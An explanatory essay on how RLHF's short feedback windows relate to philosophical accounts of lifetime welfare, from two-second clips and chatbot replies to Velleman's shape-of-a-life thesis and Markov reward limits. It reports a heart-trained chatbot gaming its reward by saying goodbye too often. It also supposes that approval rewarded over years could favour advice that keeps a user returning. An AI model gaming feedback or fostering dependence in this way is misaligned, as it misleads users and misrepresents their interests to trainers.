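# Short-horizon feedback in reward learning and the value of a life over time

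## How do AI systems learn from short clips and single responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers have used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and it is now a standard step in making the language models behind chatbots. The person judging usually sees very little, perhaps two seconds of video or a single reply. Yet some of what makes a life go well takes years to appear, either because consequences come late or because the value lies in how earlier and later parts relate. Whether brief judgements can reflect this kind of value depends partly on how the training procedure uses them.

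In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and its trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions over an episode, such as one game. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over the trajectory. In an arcade game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and one that only roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted.

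Their remedy was to learn the reward from human choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to two groups who independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. The 2017 paper scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Researchers now often cite that paper as the seminal reference for RLHF, and chatbot training commonly uses the same central formula.

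### Learning a reward from two-second clips

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. Software cuts pairs of short segments of behaviour from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person as movie clips. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which clip the person will choose, and its predictions are the only reward the agent gets.

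The judges were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Each clip ran for 1 to 2 seconds. On average, the contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to pick the better clip, declare a tie or say they couldn't tell.

The reward model has to put a number on every single step, although nobody ever rated a single step. What closes the gap is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Add up the predicted rewards inside each clip to get its partial return, and write R₁ and R₂ for the two totals. The predicted probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is then

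P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two clips with equal total rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the step-by-step rewards to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices, with the heaviest penalties for predictions that were confident and wrong. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

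The policy then trains on the reward model's output as if it were a game score. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched the performance of conventional reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, though the agents learned a substantial amount on most of them. One simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

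### Why the clips were short

Christiano and colleagues used short clips because human time was scarce and they wanted as much information as possible from each minute of it. On the robotics tasks, matching the results from clips with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to work out what they were looking at even in a very short clip, and for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. In that linear range, doubling a clip's length would roughly double the judging time but less than double the information, so the team tried to pick the shortest length in the range.

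Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories in work from 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues used clips a second or two long, on much more complex tasks, and gathered about a hundred times more comparisons for less than ten times more human time. Short clips are a good choice when they contain the relevant evidence, which they didn't always do, even in arcade games. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

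The instructions further limited what contractors could consider: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, contractors were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they were to give it no credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. The evaluation window, the stretch of behaviour and consequences that a judge sees before giving feedback, therefore excluded the past as well as the future.

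People judging a short clip can still credit a position for what they know it usually leads to. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. Human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgments beat a standard algorithm that learned from the real score. It is harder to say how far this anticipation can replace seeing what happens later.

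### How an agent learns beyond the clip

Judgements of two-second clips can teach an agent to act in ways that only help later. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine with a limited air supply. Judges mark the agent down when the air runs out, and they don't have to foresee this ten seconds earlier. The reward model learns to assign low reward to running out of air. The reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds up predicted rewards over many steps, can then learn that surfacing in time avoids the loss. Short clips suffice here because the game continues after each one, and another clip can show the later consequence.

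How far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that re-weights future rewards (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the usual measure of the agent's effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. The weights shrink gradually rather than dropping to zero at the horizon, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one, while a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

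Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for Atari, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and 0.995 for the robots, which gives about 200. An Atari clip of 25 steps lasted 1.7 seconds, so the Atari agent's horizon was just under seven seconds, about four times as long as the clips its judges saw.

The formula sums the rewards within a clip without discounting. According to a footnote in the paper, this treats the judge as indifferent to when things happen in the clip, and discounting would also have been reasonable. For example, a clip whose steps earn 0, 1 and 2 has the same total as one whose steps earn 2, 1 and 0, so the formula gives each an equal chance of being preferred. This hardly matters over two seconds. Over a lifetime, the same assumption makes a life that goes from bad to good worth exactly as much as one that goes from good to bad, which is a substantive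 claim about value rather than a modelling convenience.

The paper's equations use a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action (in the Atari experiments, on the last four observations). In another footnote, Christiano and colleagues note that the reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations, computed by a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs. So a reward model trained on comparisons can take the whole history into account. This matters because there are goals that no Markov reward can express, a limit that Lambert also mentions.

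Some preferences about a clip as a whole avoid that limit. In the contractors' guide for a robot arm reaching for a target, an arm that was near the target for a while and far from it for a while ranked below one that stayed at a middling distance throughout. Adding up a penalty for each moment can reproduce this ranking, even though it sounds like a judgement about the shape of the clip. If the penalty is the square of the distance, an arm at distances 0 and 2 gets a total of 0 + 4 = 4, and an arm that stays at distance 1 gets 1 + 1 = 2.

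### From clips to chatbot replies

For a chatbot, the comparison is between two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips. The formula is the same, except that each reply gets one score for the whole text instead of a sum over steps. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes this as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets feedback, and then the episode ends.

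That ending makes a large difference. The submarine's empty air tank turned up in a later clip, so the algorithm could trace the loss back to the decision that caused it. A chatbot's reply has no later clip, so if advice given on Monday turns out badly on Thursday, the training data doesn't record it, and the reward model keeps scoring such advice by how it looked on Monday.

Data collection follows the same pattern. In the typical arrangement that Lambert describes, an annotator chats with a model, sees two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale, often of five or eight points. Training then commonly uses only which reply was preferred. In a longer conversation, annotators normally give a preference only on the final prompt. Some projects ask for a preference at every turn and continue with the chosen reply, but annotators still make each choice before anyone knows what it will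 lead to. Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or side-by-side choices from users, and they differ on whether they train on this feedback or use it only for evaluation. In mathematics and some other domains, an automatic check of correctness can replace these judgments.

Companies disclose little about what they do in practice, so it is hard to be more definite. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

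One detailed public account of training on live users' reactions is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It describes work on Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. The team took a million examples from live traffic, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. The model's input included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation but nothing after the reply. Policy training then mixed the heart score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

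In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a light weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and lowered measured helpfulness by 4%. A heavier weight raised the rate by 28%, from roughly 0.100% of replies to 0.128%, and lowered measured helpfulness by 16%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

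The heavily weighted version also started saying goodbye too much. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and one high-scoring reply answered a user's greeting by thanking them for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Many of these hearts were plausibly responses to a whole pleasant conversation, but the training data attached them to the last message, which was often a farewell.

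Han and colleagues found that users whose rate of leaving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. This is a correlation. The analysis controlled for some first-day activity, but people who like a chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. Continued use is also a weak measure of how a person is doing. Han and colleagues warn that modelling gets much more difficult with longer-term signals, and they leave optimising for retention to future work.

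### Judging whole conversations

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn work on language models, describes a move from optimising single replies towards optimising entire conversations. Lang and colleagues give the clearest argument for this. Suppose a user asks a question too vague to answer well, and a rater has to compare a reply that answers anyway with one that asks for more detail. The rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing what the user says next and how much the eventual answer improves.

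Their method therefore uses a single comparison between two finished conversations. For each possible reply along the way, the algorithm estimates how likely the conversation is to win its comparison if it continues from there. It can then credit a clarifying question for the answer that the question makes possible. Lang and colleagues tested this with a small language model playing a teacher opposite a simulated student. A written set of principles for effective learning guided the preference judgements. Multi-turn training clearly beat the single-turn baselines.

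Multi-turn training also loosens the additive assumption. The preference covers the whole conversation, including its order, so it need not be a sum of scores for separate turns. A lesson that builds from easy to hard could be preferred to the same explanations in a scrambled order.

The judge still sees nothing after the last message, so whether the student remembers anything next month does not affect the judgment. Lang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the model played a car dealer trying to get the highest sale price, and learning from comparisons alone worked about as well as learning from the price directly. The conversation includes the price but not how the buyer feels about the car a year later, so planning further ahead within the conversation does not by itself make the dealer better for the buyer.

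### Three lengths of time

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to retrain as a programmer, spends a minute on the reply, gives it a thumbs up and acts on the advice for a decade. The evaluation window covers the conversation so far and that one reply. The optimisation horizon, or how far ahead training rewards the system for the effects of its actions, also ends at that reply, because the episode ends there. The outcome horizon, or how long the consequences that matter take to appear, is ten years.

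A developer can change the optimisation horizon without widening the evaluation window. The Atari agents, for example, optimised over seven seconds, while their judges watched two-second clips. If the developer joined all of the nurse's later chats into one long episode and rewarded the system for every thumbs up, the optimisation horizon might run to years, while each judgement would still cover a minute of reading. The system would then have an incentive to give whatever career advice led to the most approval in future chats. That might be good advice, or it might be advice that keeps the nurse coming back with problems.

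A higher discount factor does not help by itself either. With one step per day, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 days, and a result ten years away has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶. An effective horizon of ten years needs γ of about 0.9997. But the weight only matters if there is a reward in year ten, so if the thumbs up is the last thing recorded, even γ = 1 makes no difference.

The feedback needed in year ten depends on the kind of value at stake. If the worth of the nurse's career is the total of how good each year is, the problem is delayed value, which adds up moment by moment but falls after the evaluation window. Yearly ratings could capture it in principle, but changing preferences complicate even this case. Reinforcement learning assumes that the same situation always earns the same reward, whereas Lambert points out that human preferences drift with experience. Someone who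 was a nurse at thirty may want different things as a programmer at forty.

But perhaps the career is good partly because a miserable year of retraining led to work the nurse loves. This kind of value is trajectory-level, meaning it depends on how the parts of a life relate to one another. Rating each of the ten years on its own would give the same total even if the miserable year had come last and led to nothing.

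## What kinds of value appear only over years?

The nurse's miserable year of retraining seems to be worth more because of what it led to. Philosophers of well-being, who study what makes a life go well for the person living it, have long disputed whether it really is. They distinguish momentary welfare, which is how well a person is faring at a given time, from lifetime welfare, which is how well the person's life goes as a whole. Bramble writes in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* that almost everyone who writes on the subject assumes people have both, along with levels of welfare for periods in between, such as a week or a year. None of these measures how admirable a life is or how good a story it would make.

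The simplest way to measure the welfare in a whole life is to add up the person's welfare at each moment. On a graph of momentary welfare against age, lifetime welfare would be the area under the curve. The leading defenders of this additive view are hedonists, who think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. If they are right, a good year adds the same amount to lifetime welfare whether it comes at nineteen or at ninety.

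### Velleman's argument against adding up

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives. One rises from a deprived childhood and years of setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other declines from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to a disastrous middle age and a miserable old age. Each life mirrors the other, so their totals of momentary welfare are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the first life better. The shape-of-a-life thesis is that a life that improves is better than one that declines when both have the same total momentary welfare.

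His argument doesn't need the thesis to be true. He points out that someone might also prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment, or the reverse. These are all reasonable opinions about lives with equal totals, but if welfare is additive, they are all wrong from the start.

Velleman also objects that adding up well-being over time would make a happy childhood count like money in the bank, so that fifteen good years would permanently raise the minimum value a life could have, and fifteen bad years would lower the maximum. He doubts that anyone reads the opening chapters of a biography this way. This objection seems less persuasive than his example of the two lives, since fifteen years out of eighty leave plenty of room for a life to turn out well or badly. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) also answer a similar argument by pointing out that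 parents go to great lengths to give their children good childhoods.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, sets out the main argument in steps. In simpler words, they are:

1. The additive view is true only if summing the momentary welfare in a stretch of life gives the welfare of the whole stretch.
2. The relations between events, especially their places in a story, can affect how good the whole stretch is.
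3. Those relations can't affect how well off the person is at any single moment.
4. So the sum can miss something that affects the welfare of the whole, and the additive view is false.

The first premise just spells out what the additive view means, so the dispute is about the second and third.

To support the second premise, Velleman compares two lives. In one, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows immediately. In the other, the couple stay together and the troubled years lead to happiness as the relationship matures. At every moment, you are as well off in one life as in the other, but you regard the bad years as a dead loss in the first and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman prefers the second life, in which the later happiness redeems the bad years instead of only making up for them.

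To test whether the second life is better only because it fulfils an old wish to be happy with the first spouse, he adds a rival wish. Suppose that throughout the ten years you longed just as strongly to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the marriage that recovers. He concludes that the value lies in effort paying off, not in the satisfaction of desires as such.

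He makes a related point about learning from misfortune. People think it is important to draw a lesson from a personal tragedy. If only the total counted, an equally valuable lesson from a book would do just as well.

Velleman accepts the third premise because he takes momentary welfare to concern only the present. When someone grows up in hardship and later achieves everything they hoped for, we might say that their adulthood compensated for their youth, but not that it made their youth better. He compares this to the way we value food, where the values of separate items don't simply add up. A second egg roll is worth less to you than the first, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the two would be worth separately. Similarly, we judge how well off someone is at a given moment without considering how that moment interacts with others, so these judgements may not sum to the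 right judgement of the whole.

Velleman thinks an upward slope in well-being matters because of the story it usually reflects. He suspects that an aspiring politician who was offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else about his life, wouldn't care which he got. The politician would care if he learned that the early success came before a sudden fall and the late success came after a long climb. Lean years might also end in either an election victory or a lottery win. His welfare might rise by the same amount either way, but only the election victory would make his struggles a good investment.

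Velleman concludes from this that no formula can calculate the value of a life from amounts of momentary welfare, even if it takes their order into account. The two marriages have the same curve, so anyone who knew only the curve could not tell them apart. He also thinks that some bad turns in a life may be impossible to offset with any amount of extra momentary welfare. But he still thinks momentary welfare matters. People live from moment to moment and also have a view of their life as a whole, and in his opinion they have genuine interests of both sorts, neither of which automatically overrides the other.

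### Is it the slope, the ending or the story?

Other philosophers share the preference for the uphill life but explain it differently. Joshua Glasgow, whom Dorsey quotes, holds that gains and losses of welfare matter in themselves. If Dora loses someone she loves, the person's absence and her many later moments of sadness are bad for her. Glasgow thinks it is also bad for her that she is so much worse off than before. A declining life contains losses of this kind and an improving life contains gains, whether or not any story connects the good times with the bad. Fletcher reports in *All's Well That Ends Well?* that Frances Kamm also thinks inclines are better than declines, even when neither life does more to redeem its bad periods.

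If this is right, it should presumably apply to short periods too. Dorsey imagines having a great Friday night, a terrible hangover on Saturday and a partial recovery on Sunday. In a second weekend, he has the hangover on Friday, recovers slightly on Saturday and has the great night on Sunday. He can't see why the second weekend would be better. Glasgow accepts that it is better, so the example will only persuade people who share Dorsey's reaction.

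Two sporting careers make a better test because they involve whole lives. John Riggins, an American football player, peaked at thirty-three, and Jack McKeon, a baseball manager, won the World Series in his seventies. Dorsey assumes that Riggins's welfare declined afterwards and that McKeon's kept rising, but he doesn't think this is a reason to prefer McKeon's life. Both men succeeded at what they set out to do, and each did so at a suitable age for that kind of project. Dorsey thinks an upward slope is often a sign that someone's long-term projects worked out, but that it has no value of its own.

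Fletcher raises a different problem, which is that you can give a life an upward slope by making the beginning worse as well as by making the end better. If the slope is valuable, parents who expect their child to have a pleasant adulthood have some reason to move to a duller town so that the child's early years will be a bit worse. Or suppose that an accident has wiped out your memory of the first half of your life. Fletcher doesn't think you have any reason to hope to learn that it was horrible. Glasgow has suggested in reply that the harm of a worse beginning always outweighs the benefit of the slope. That would explain why nobody should move to the duller town, but it means that any loss of momentary welfare, however small, cancels the value of the slope, which Fletcher considers ad hoc.

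Fletcher also raises this objection against the narrative explanation, but it seems weaker there. A childhood that parents have deliberately made dull doesn't lead to anything, and nothing later redeems it, so a defender of the narrative explanation can deny that the dullness improves the child's life. His other objection is harder to answer. He thinks a short life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even for a very young child with a fatal condition. Such a life is too short to contain projects or redemption, so its story can't explain why the improving life is preferable.

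Fletcher himself proposes that momentary welfare counts for more at the end of a life than at any other time. This would explain why people usually prefer uphill lives, which end well, to downhill lives, which end badly, without giving anyone a reason to make the beginning of a life worse. He points out that it is worse to learn that someone you loved was in great pain in their final moments than that they went through equally bad pain in middle age. He also thinks that if two strangers were in equal agony and you had one dose of painkiller, you would have slightly more reason to give it to the one who was about to die.

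These examples are plausible, but they support a weaker claim than the shape-of-a-life thesis. Fletcher suggests that the end of a life may be as short as a person's last conscious hours. Suppose the uphill and downhill lives both end with the same peaceful day, and their earlier years still contain equal total well-being. If the uphill life still seems better, something other than the ending must explain it. Fletcher allows that endings could be one factor among several.

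### The case for adding up

Someone can believe that the story of a life affects its value and still hold that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments. Dorsey accepts the second premise of the argument and rejects the third. He thinks winning the Heisman Trophy, an award in American college football, is a better moment for someone who trained for years than for someone who wins it by accident. He also thinks O. J. Simpson's win was worth less to Simpson at the time because of his later public downfall. If the relations between events already affect the value of each moment, then the sum of those values takes the relations into account.

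Dorsey notes that his version can rank lives in the same order as Velleman's, so he thinks the difference between them matters little. But it matters to anyone who wants to score moments as they happen. Velleman thinks that a person's welfare today depends only on what happens today, and that the story of their life matters when we assess the whole life. If Dorsey is right, their welfare today also depends partly on what happens years from now.

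Hersch and Weltman adopt a three-part definition of atomism: momentary welfare is more basic than lifetime welfare, welfare at a time depends only on what happens at that time, and the order of the moments doesn't affect the total. Holists reject at least one of these claims. Dorsey is a holist by this definition because he thinks past and future events affect how good a moment is.

The simplest atomist reply to Velleman is that we don't imagine lives with equal totals. People tend to feel hope and later pride when their lives improve, and regret when their lives get worse. We probably include these feelings when we picture the two lives, even though we have been told that the totals are the same. The improving life then seems better because we have imagined it with more good moments.

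Velleman anticipates this kind of reply and answers that people who prefer the uphill life wouldn't explain their preference that way. They would simply say that it is better for a life to improve than to decline. That is fairly weak evidence, since people often don't know what drives their intuitions. Dorsey tries to remove the feelings from the example. He supposes that Simpson is unhappy about being in prison but never dwells on having once been better off. Dorsey still thinks the downfall makes Simpson's life worse. This helps only if we can leave the feelings out when we imagine the case.

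The same worry applies to the marriages. In Velleman's description, you regard your first ten years as a dead loss in one life and as the foundation of your happiness in the other. Those are present attitudes, and someone who looks back on a wasted decade will normally feel worse for it. An atomist can say that the recovered marriage seems better because of this difference in feeling rather than the relation between the years. If you remove the attitudes as well, it becomes less obvious which life to prefer.

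Hersch and Weltman have a more ambitious reply that doesn't rely on feelings. They divide welfare at a moment into three components. Discrete welfare is what is good or bad in the moment by itself, such as pleasure. Retrospective welfare is the value the moment has in light of what has already happened. Expectational welfare is the value it has in light of what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen later. An actor who wins an Academy Award after twenty-five years in obscurity is better off that night than one who wins it easily, because he struggled for it, whether or not he is thinking about the struggle at the time.

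Given these components, Hersch and Weltman argue that changing the slope of a life also changes its total welfare. Success is worth more at each moment when it follows hardship, so the uphill life contains more momentary welfare. If some theory of welfare does allow the totals to stay equal, they accept that the two lives are equally good.

It is debatable how much this supports adding up, since a critic could say that value still depends on the story and that Hersch and Weltman have only moved the story inside the moment. But their view does differ from one like Dorsey's about luck. Suppose an athlete trains hard with a good chance of winning a championship, then loses because of a freak accident. On a view like Dorsey's, the defeat reduces the value the training had at the time. Hersch and Weltman think the training was worth as much as the athlete could reasonably expect it to be, just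 as an investment can be a good one even if it turns out badly. They admit that this leaves out part of a common intuition. If a physicist dies before finishing his life's work and a fluke later prevents his students from completing it, they have to say the fluke does no damage to his life.

Hersch and Weltman's later paper, *It's Not the Slope that Matters* (2024), explains the preference for uphill lives without assuming that it is about slope. They compare Benjamin Button, who is born old and ages backwards, with a Button who lives through the same stages in the usual order. At any point in the ordinary Button's life, better things lie ahead and worse things lie behind. It makes sense to want that, but someone whose life has been getting worse would want it too, and if he got it, his life would be V-shaped rather than uphill. This explains well what people want in the middle of their lives,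 but it explains less well why someone would prefer one of two finished lives when neither has any future left.

Velleman holds that the shape of a life is good for the person without being good for them at any particular time. Fletcher cites a critique of this idea by Stephen Campbell. Dorsey and the atomists avoid the question of when this benefit occurs by assigning all the value to moments.

Bramble, by contrast, denies that momentary welfare exists. In his view, nobody is ever well or badly off at a moment, or during a week or a year, and the only genuine well-being is how well a life as a whole goes for someone. If he is right, there is nothing to add up, so the premise that the two lives have equal totals doesn't make sense, and asking how well someone is doing right now is, taken literally, a mistake. This is a minority position, and it conflicts with ordinary talk about having a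 bad day.

### Four kinds of long-run value

Some kinds of long-run value don't depend on which side of this debate is right. We can separate four of them by how much of a life someone has to know to assess them.

Some value is delayed. If the nurse retrains and gets ten more enjoyable years of work, each year is good when it happens, and the order of the years doesn't matter. To assess the advice to retrain, you need to know how the later years went and have some idea of how they would have gone otherwise, but you don't need a theory of life stories. Delayed value therefore matters even if the shape-of-a-life thesis is false. An additivist has good reason to care about it, since most of the welfare in a young person's life is still to come.

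Accumulated capacities, such as skills and friendships, are ones that people build up gradually and then draw on. One evening of programming practice may be frustrating and produce nothing useful, while the hundredth is valuable largely because of the ninety-nine before it. A test can measure the nurse's present skill without any record of how she acquired it, but to know what one evening contributed, you need to compare her skill before and after and see what she later did with it. Friendship depends more on history, because even a very likeable stranger is not an old friend. An additivist can count the benefits of both skills and friendships through the better moments they make possible.

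Glasgow and Kamm find value in a life getting better rather than worse, which is the value of direction. Assessing it requires at least two measurements of a person's welfare, in the right order, and judging the whole life requires knowing how welfare changed throughout it. You don't have to know what caused the changes. Fletcher's view about endings requires similar information, because on that view the same good day counts for more if it turns out to be the last. If the atomists are right, direction adds no value beyond that of the individual moments.

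The value of narrative relations depends on how particular events are connected, such as whether a struggle led to a success or merely came before it. Even with a perfect record of the nurse's welfare at every moment, you could not assess it without knowing what she was trying to do, what she gave up and whether the bad year contributed to the good ones. If Hersch and Weltman are right, her past and her reasonable expectations are enough to settle how much that year was worth at the time, but if Velleman or Dorsey is right, its place in her life can remain unsettled for decades, because a career that looks like the reward for a hard year at thirty-five may look quite different at sixty.

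## Can a sum of short-window scores represent the course of a life?

A sum of scores for short stretches of a life can represent delayed value well, provided that someone scores the later years. Direction and narrative relations both depend on more than one moment. A window of two moments is enough to capture direction, but a window of any fixed length can be too short to capture narrative relations.

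### Two lives that both total 55

Suppose we rate a person's welfare from 1 to 10 at each of ten stages of life. In one life the ratings rise from 1 to 10, and in another they fall from 10 to 1. Both add up to 55. A reward that depends only on the present rating gives both lives the same total, so it can't rank them, even if it isn't proportional to welfare. For example, subtracting 100 points for a rating of 1 would lower both totals equally, because each life contains that rating exactly once. Discounting would break the tie in favour of the falling life. With γ = 0.9 per stage, the rising life gets about 30 and the falling life about 41, because the falling life has its best stages first.

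If the reward depends on two neighbouring stages, it can include the change from one to the next. The rising life has nine changes of +1, which sum to +9, and the falling life's changes sum to −9. If each point of change counts for half a point of reward, the rising life's total is 59.5 and the falling life's is 50.5.

Judges' choices between two-stage clips can reveal how much they care about change. A clip that goes from 3 to 4 has the same total as one that goes from 4 to 3, so a model that scores each stage separately must give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, however many comparisons it trains on. With the half-point for change, the clips score 7.5 and 6.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges will choose the improving one 73% of the time. A model that takes in two stages at once can therefore learn the size of the bonus from two-stage clips. This is a modest requirement,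 since the Atari reward models of Christiano and colleagues already took in the last four observations.

The bonus depends only on the first and last ratings, because the changes between stages always add up to the last rating minus the first. If c is the weight on change, the last stage in effect counts 1 + c times and the first stage counts 1 − c times. Fletcher objects that valuing the slope gives parents a reason to make a childhood worse. Lowering the first rating by one point reduces welfare by one point and raises the bonus by c points, so it always lowers the total if c is below 1, and the rising life still scores higher. That makes Glasgow's reply to Fletcher consistent, although Fletcher could still call the limit on c ad hoc.

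Someone who thinks losses matter more than gains can weight losses more heavily, and then the middle ratings no longer cancel out. Suppose a point of gain still adds half a point but a point of loss subtracts a full point. A life with ratings of 5, 1, 9 and 5 has gains of 8 and losses of 8, so it scores 20 + 4 − 8 = 16, while a steady life of four 5s scores 20. The reward still depends on only two stages at a time.

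### A failure and a success too far apart

Velleman's claim that later success can redeem earlier failure is different, because the two events may be decades apart. Let n stand for an ordinary year, a for a failure and b for a success, and suppose that a success has extra value when it grows out of an earlier failure. The life nnannbnn has a failure in year 3 and a success in year 6, and the life nnbnnann reverses them.

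Suppose a judge or a reward model scores a life in three-year windows. The following derivation is new, not a published result, but anyone can check it by counting.

| Years in the window | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | nna | nnb |
| 2 to 4 | nan | nbn |
| 3 to 5 | ann | bnn |
| 4 to 6 | nnb | nna |
| 5 to 7 | nbn | nan |
| 6 to 8 | bnn | ann |

Both lives contain the same six windows in a different order, so their totals are equal whatever score each window gets. Collecting more judgements would make the six scores more precise, but the totals would still be equal. An average, a maximum or any other function that ignores order would also give both lives the same result.

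The same construction works for windows of any length k. The life needs at least k − 1 ordinary years before the first event, between the failure and the success, and after the last event. No window then contains both events. As the window slides, each event appears once in every position, and any remaining windows contain only ordinary years. Swapping the failure and the success therefore leaves the collection of windows unchanged. The shortest such life lasts 3k − 1 years, so even a judge who sees ten years at a time can't tell some pairs of 29-year careers apart.

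The example depends on the ordinary years at the ends. Without them the lives would be annb and bnna, and a three-year window would separate them because ann occurs only in the first. A four-year window would separate even the original pair, since annb fits inside it. A long enough window can separate any particular pair of lives, but it must span 31 years to include both a failure at twenty and a success at fifty.

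If each window is dated, a model that knows the person's age can score a success in year 6 above one in year 3, which gives the first life the higher total. But this rewards late success whether or not it redeems anything. Replacing the failure in the first life with an ordinary year gives nnnnnbnn. The same replacement in a life with no success turns nnannnnn into nnnnnnnn. No three-year window contains both year 3 and year 6, so the replacement changes the same dated windows in the same way in both lives. The failure therefore lowers the total by the same amount whether or not a success follows, whereas redemption requires it to lower the total by less when one does.

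Philosophers who locate all value in moments could accept this arithmetic. Dorsey would say that the success in year 6 of the first life is a better moment than the success in year 3 of the second, and Hersch and Weltman would agree if the earlier failure gives it more retrospective value. On their views, assigning b to both successes leaves out part of what makes each year good. But a judge who sees only years 5 to 7 would also miss that part.

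### What a sum of rewards takes for granted

Reinforcement learning researchers have asked more generally which goals a reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine Richard Sutton's suggestion that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, there is a utility function u that gives every history a number. The reward for the latest step can then be the utility it adds:

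r = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so a sum of rewards can represent Velleman's preferences about lives if each reward can depend on everything that came before it. In the example, a success would earn more if it grew out of an earlier failure. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward can require remembering the complete history, which a limited agent or observer may be unable to do.

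A Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, requires a fifth axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories you will experience, and you must add a step to the beginning of one of them. With no discounting, the axiom requires you to be indifferent about which history gets the step. Now suppose the added step is a failure, and one history contains a success that could grow out of it while the other contains only ordinary years. Anyone who thinks a success can redeem an earlier failure would want to add the failure to the history with the success. The axiom rules out this preference, so it is a substantive assumption about value.

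Abel, Dabney and colleagues found limits of this kind by counterexample in an earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and chooses a reward to convey it to a learning agent. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

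One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each situation. Two policies do this, and a reward that makes both optimal has to make both actions optimal in both situations. But then taking the same action twice is also optimal, which Alice wanted to exclude. As with the failure and the success, the value of one choice depends on what happens elsewhere. In another example, Bob moves around a grid and may go in any direction as long as he never changes it. The state contains only his position, and no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

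To test how unusual these cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different. This is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, though the environments were tiny and the researchers caution that the trends may not hold in general. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond Abel and colleagues' counterexamples by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express a task in each of three classes.

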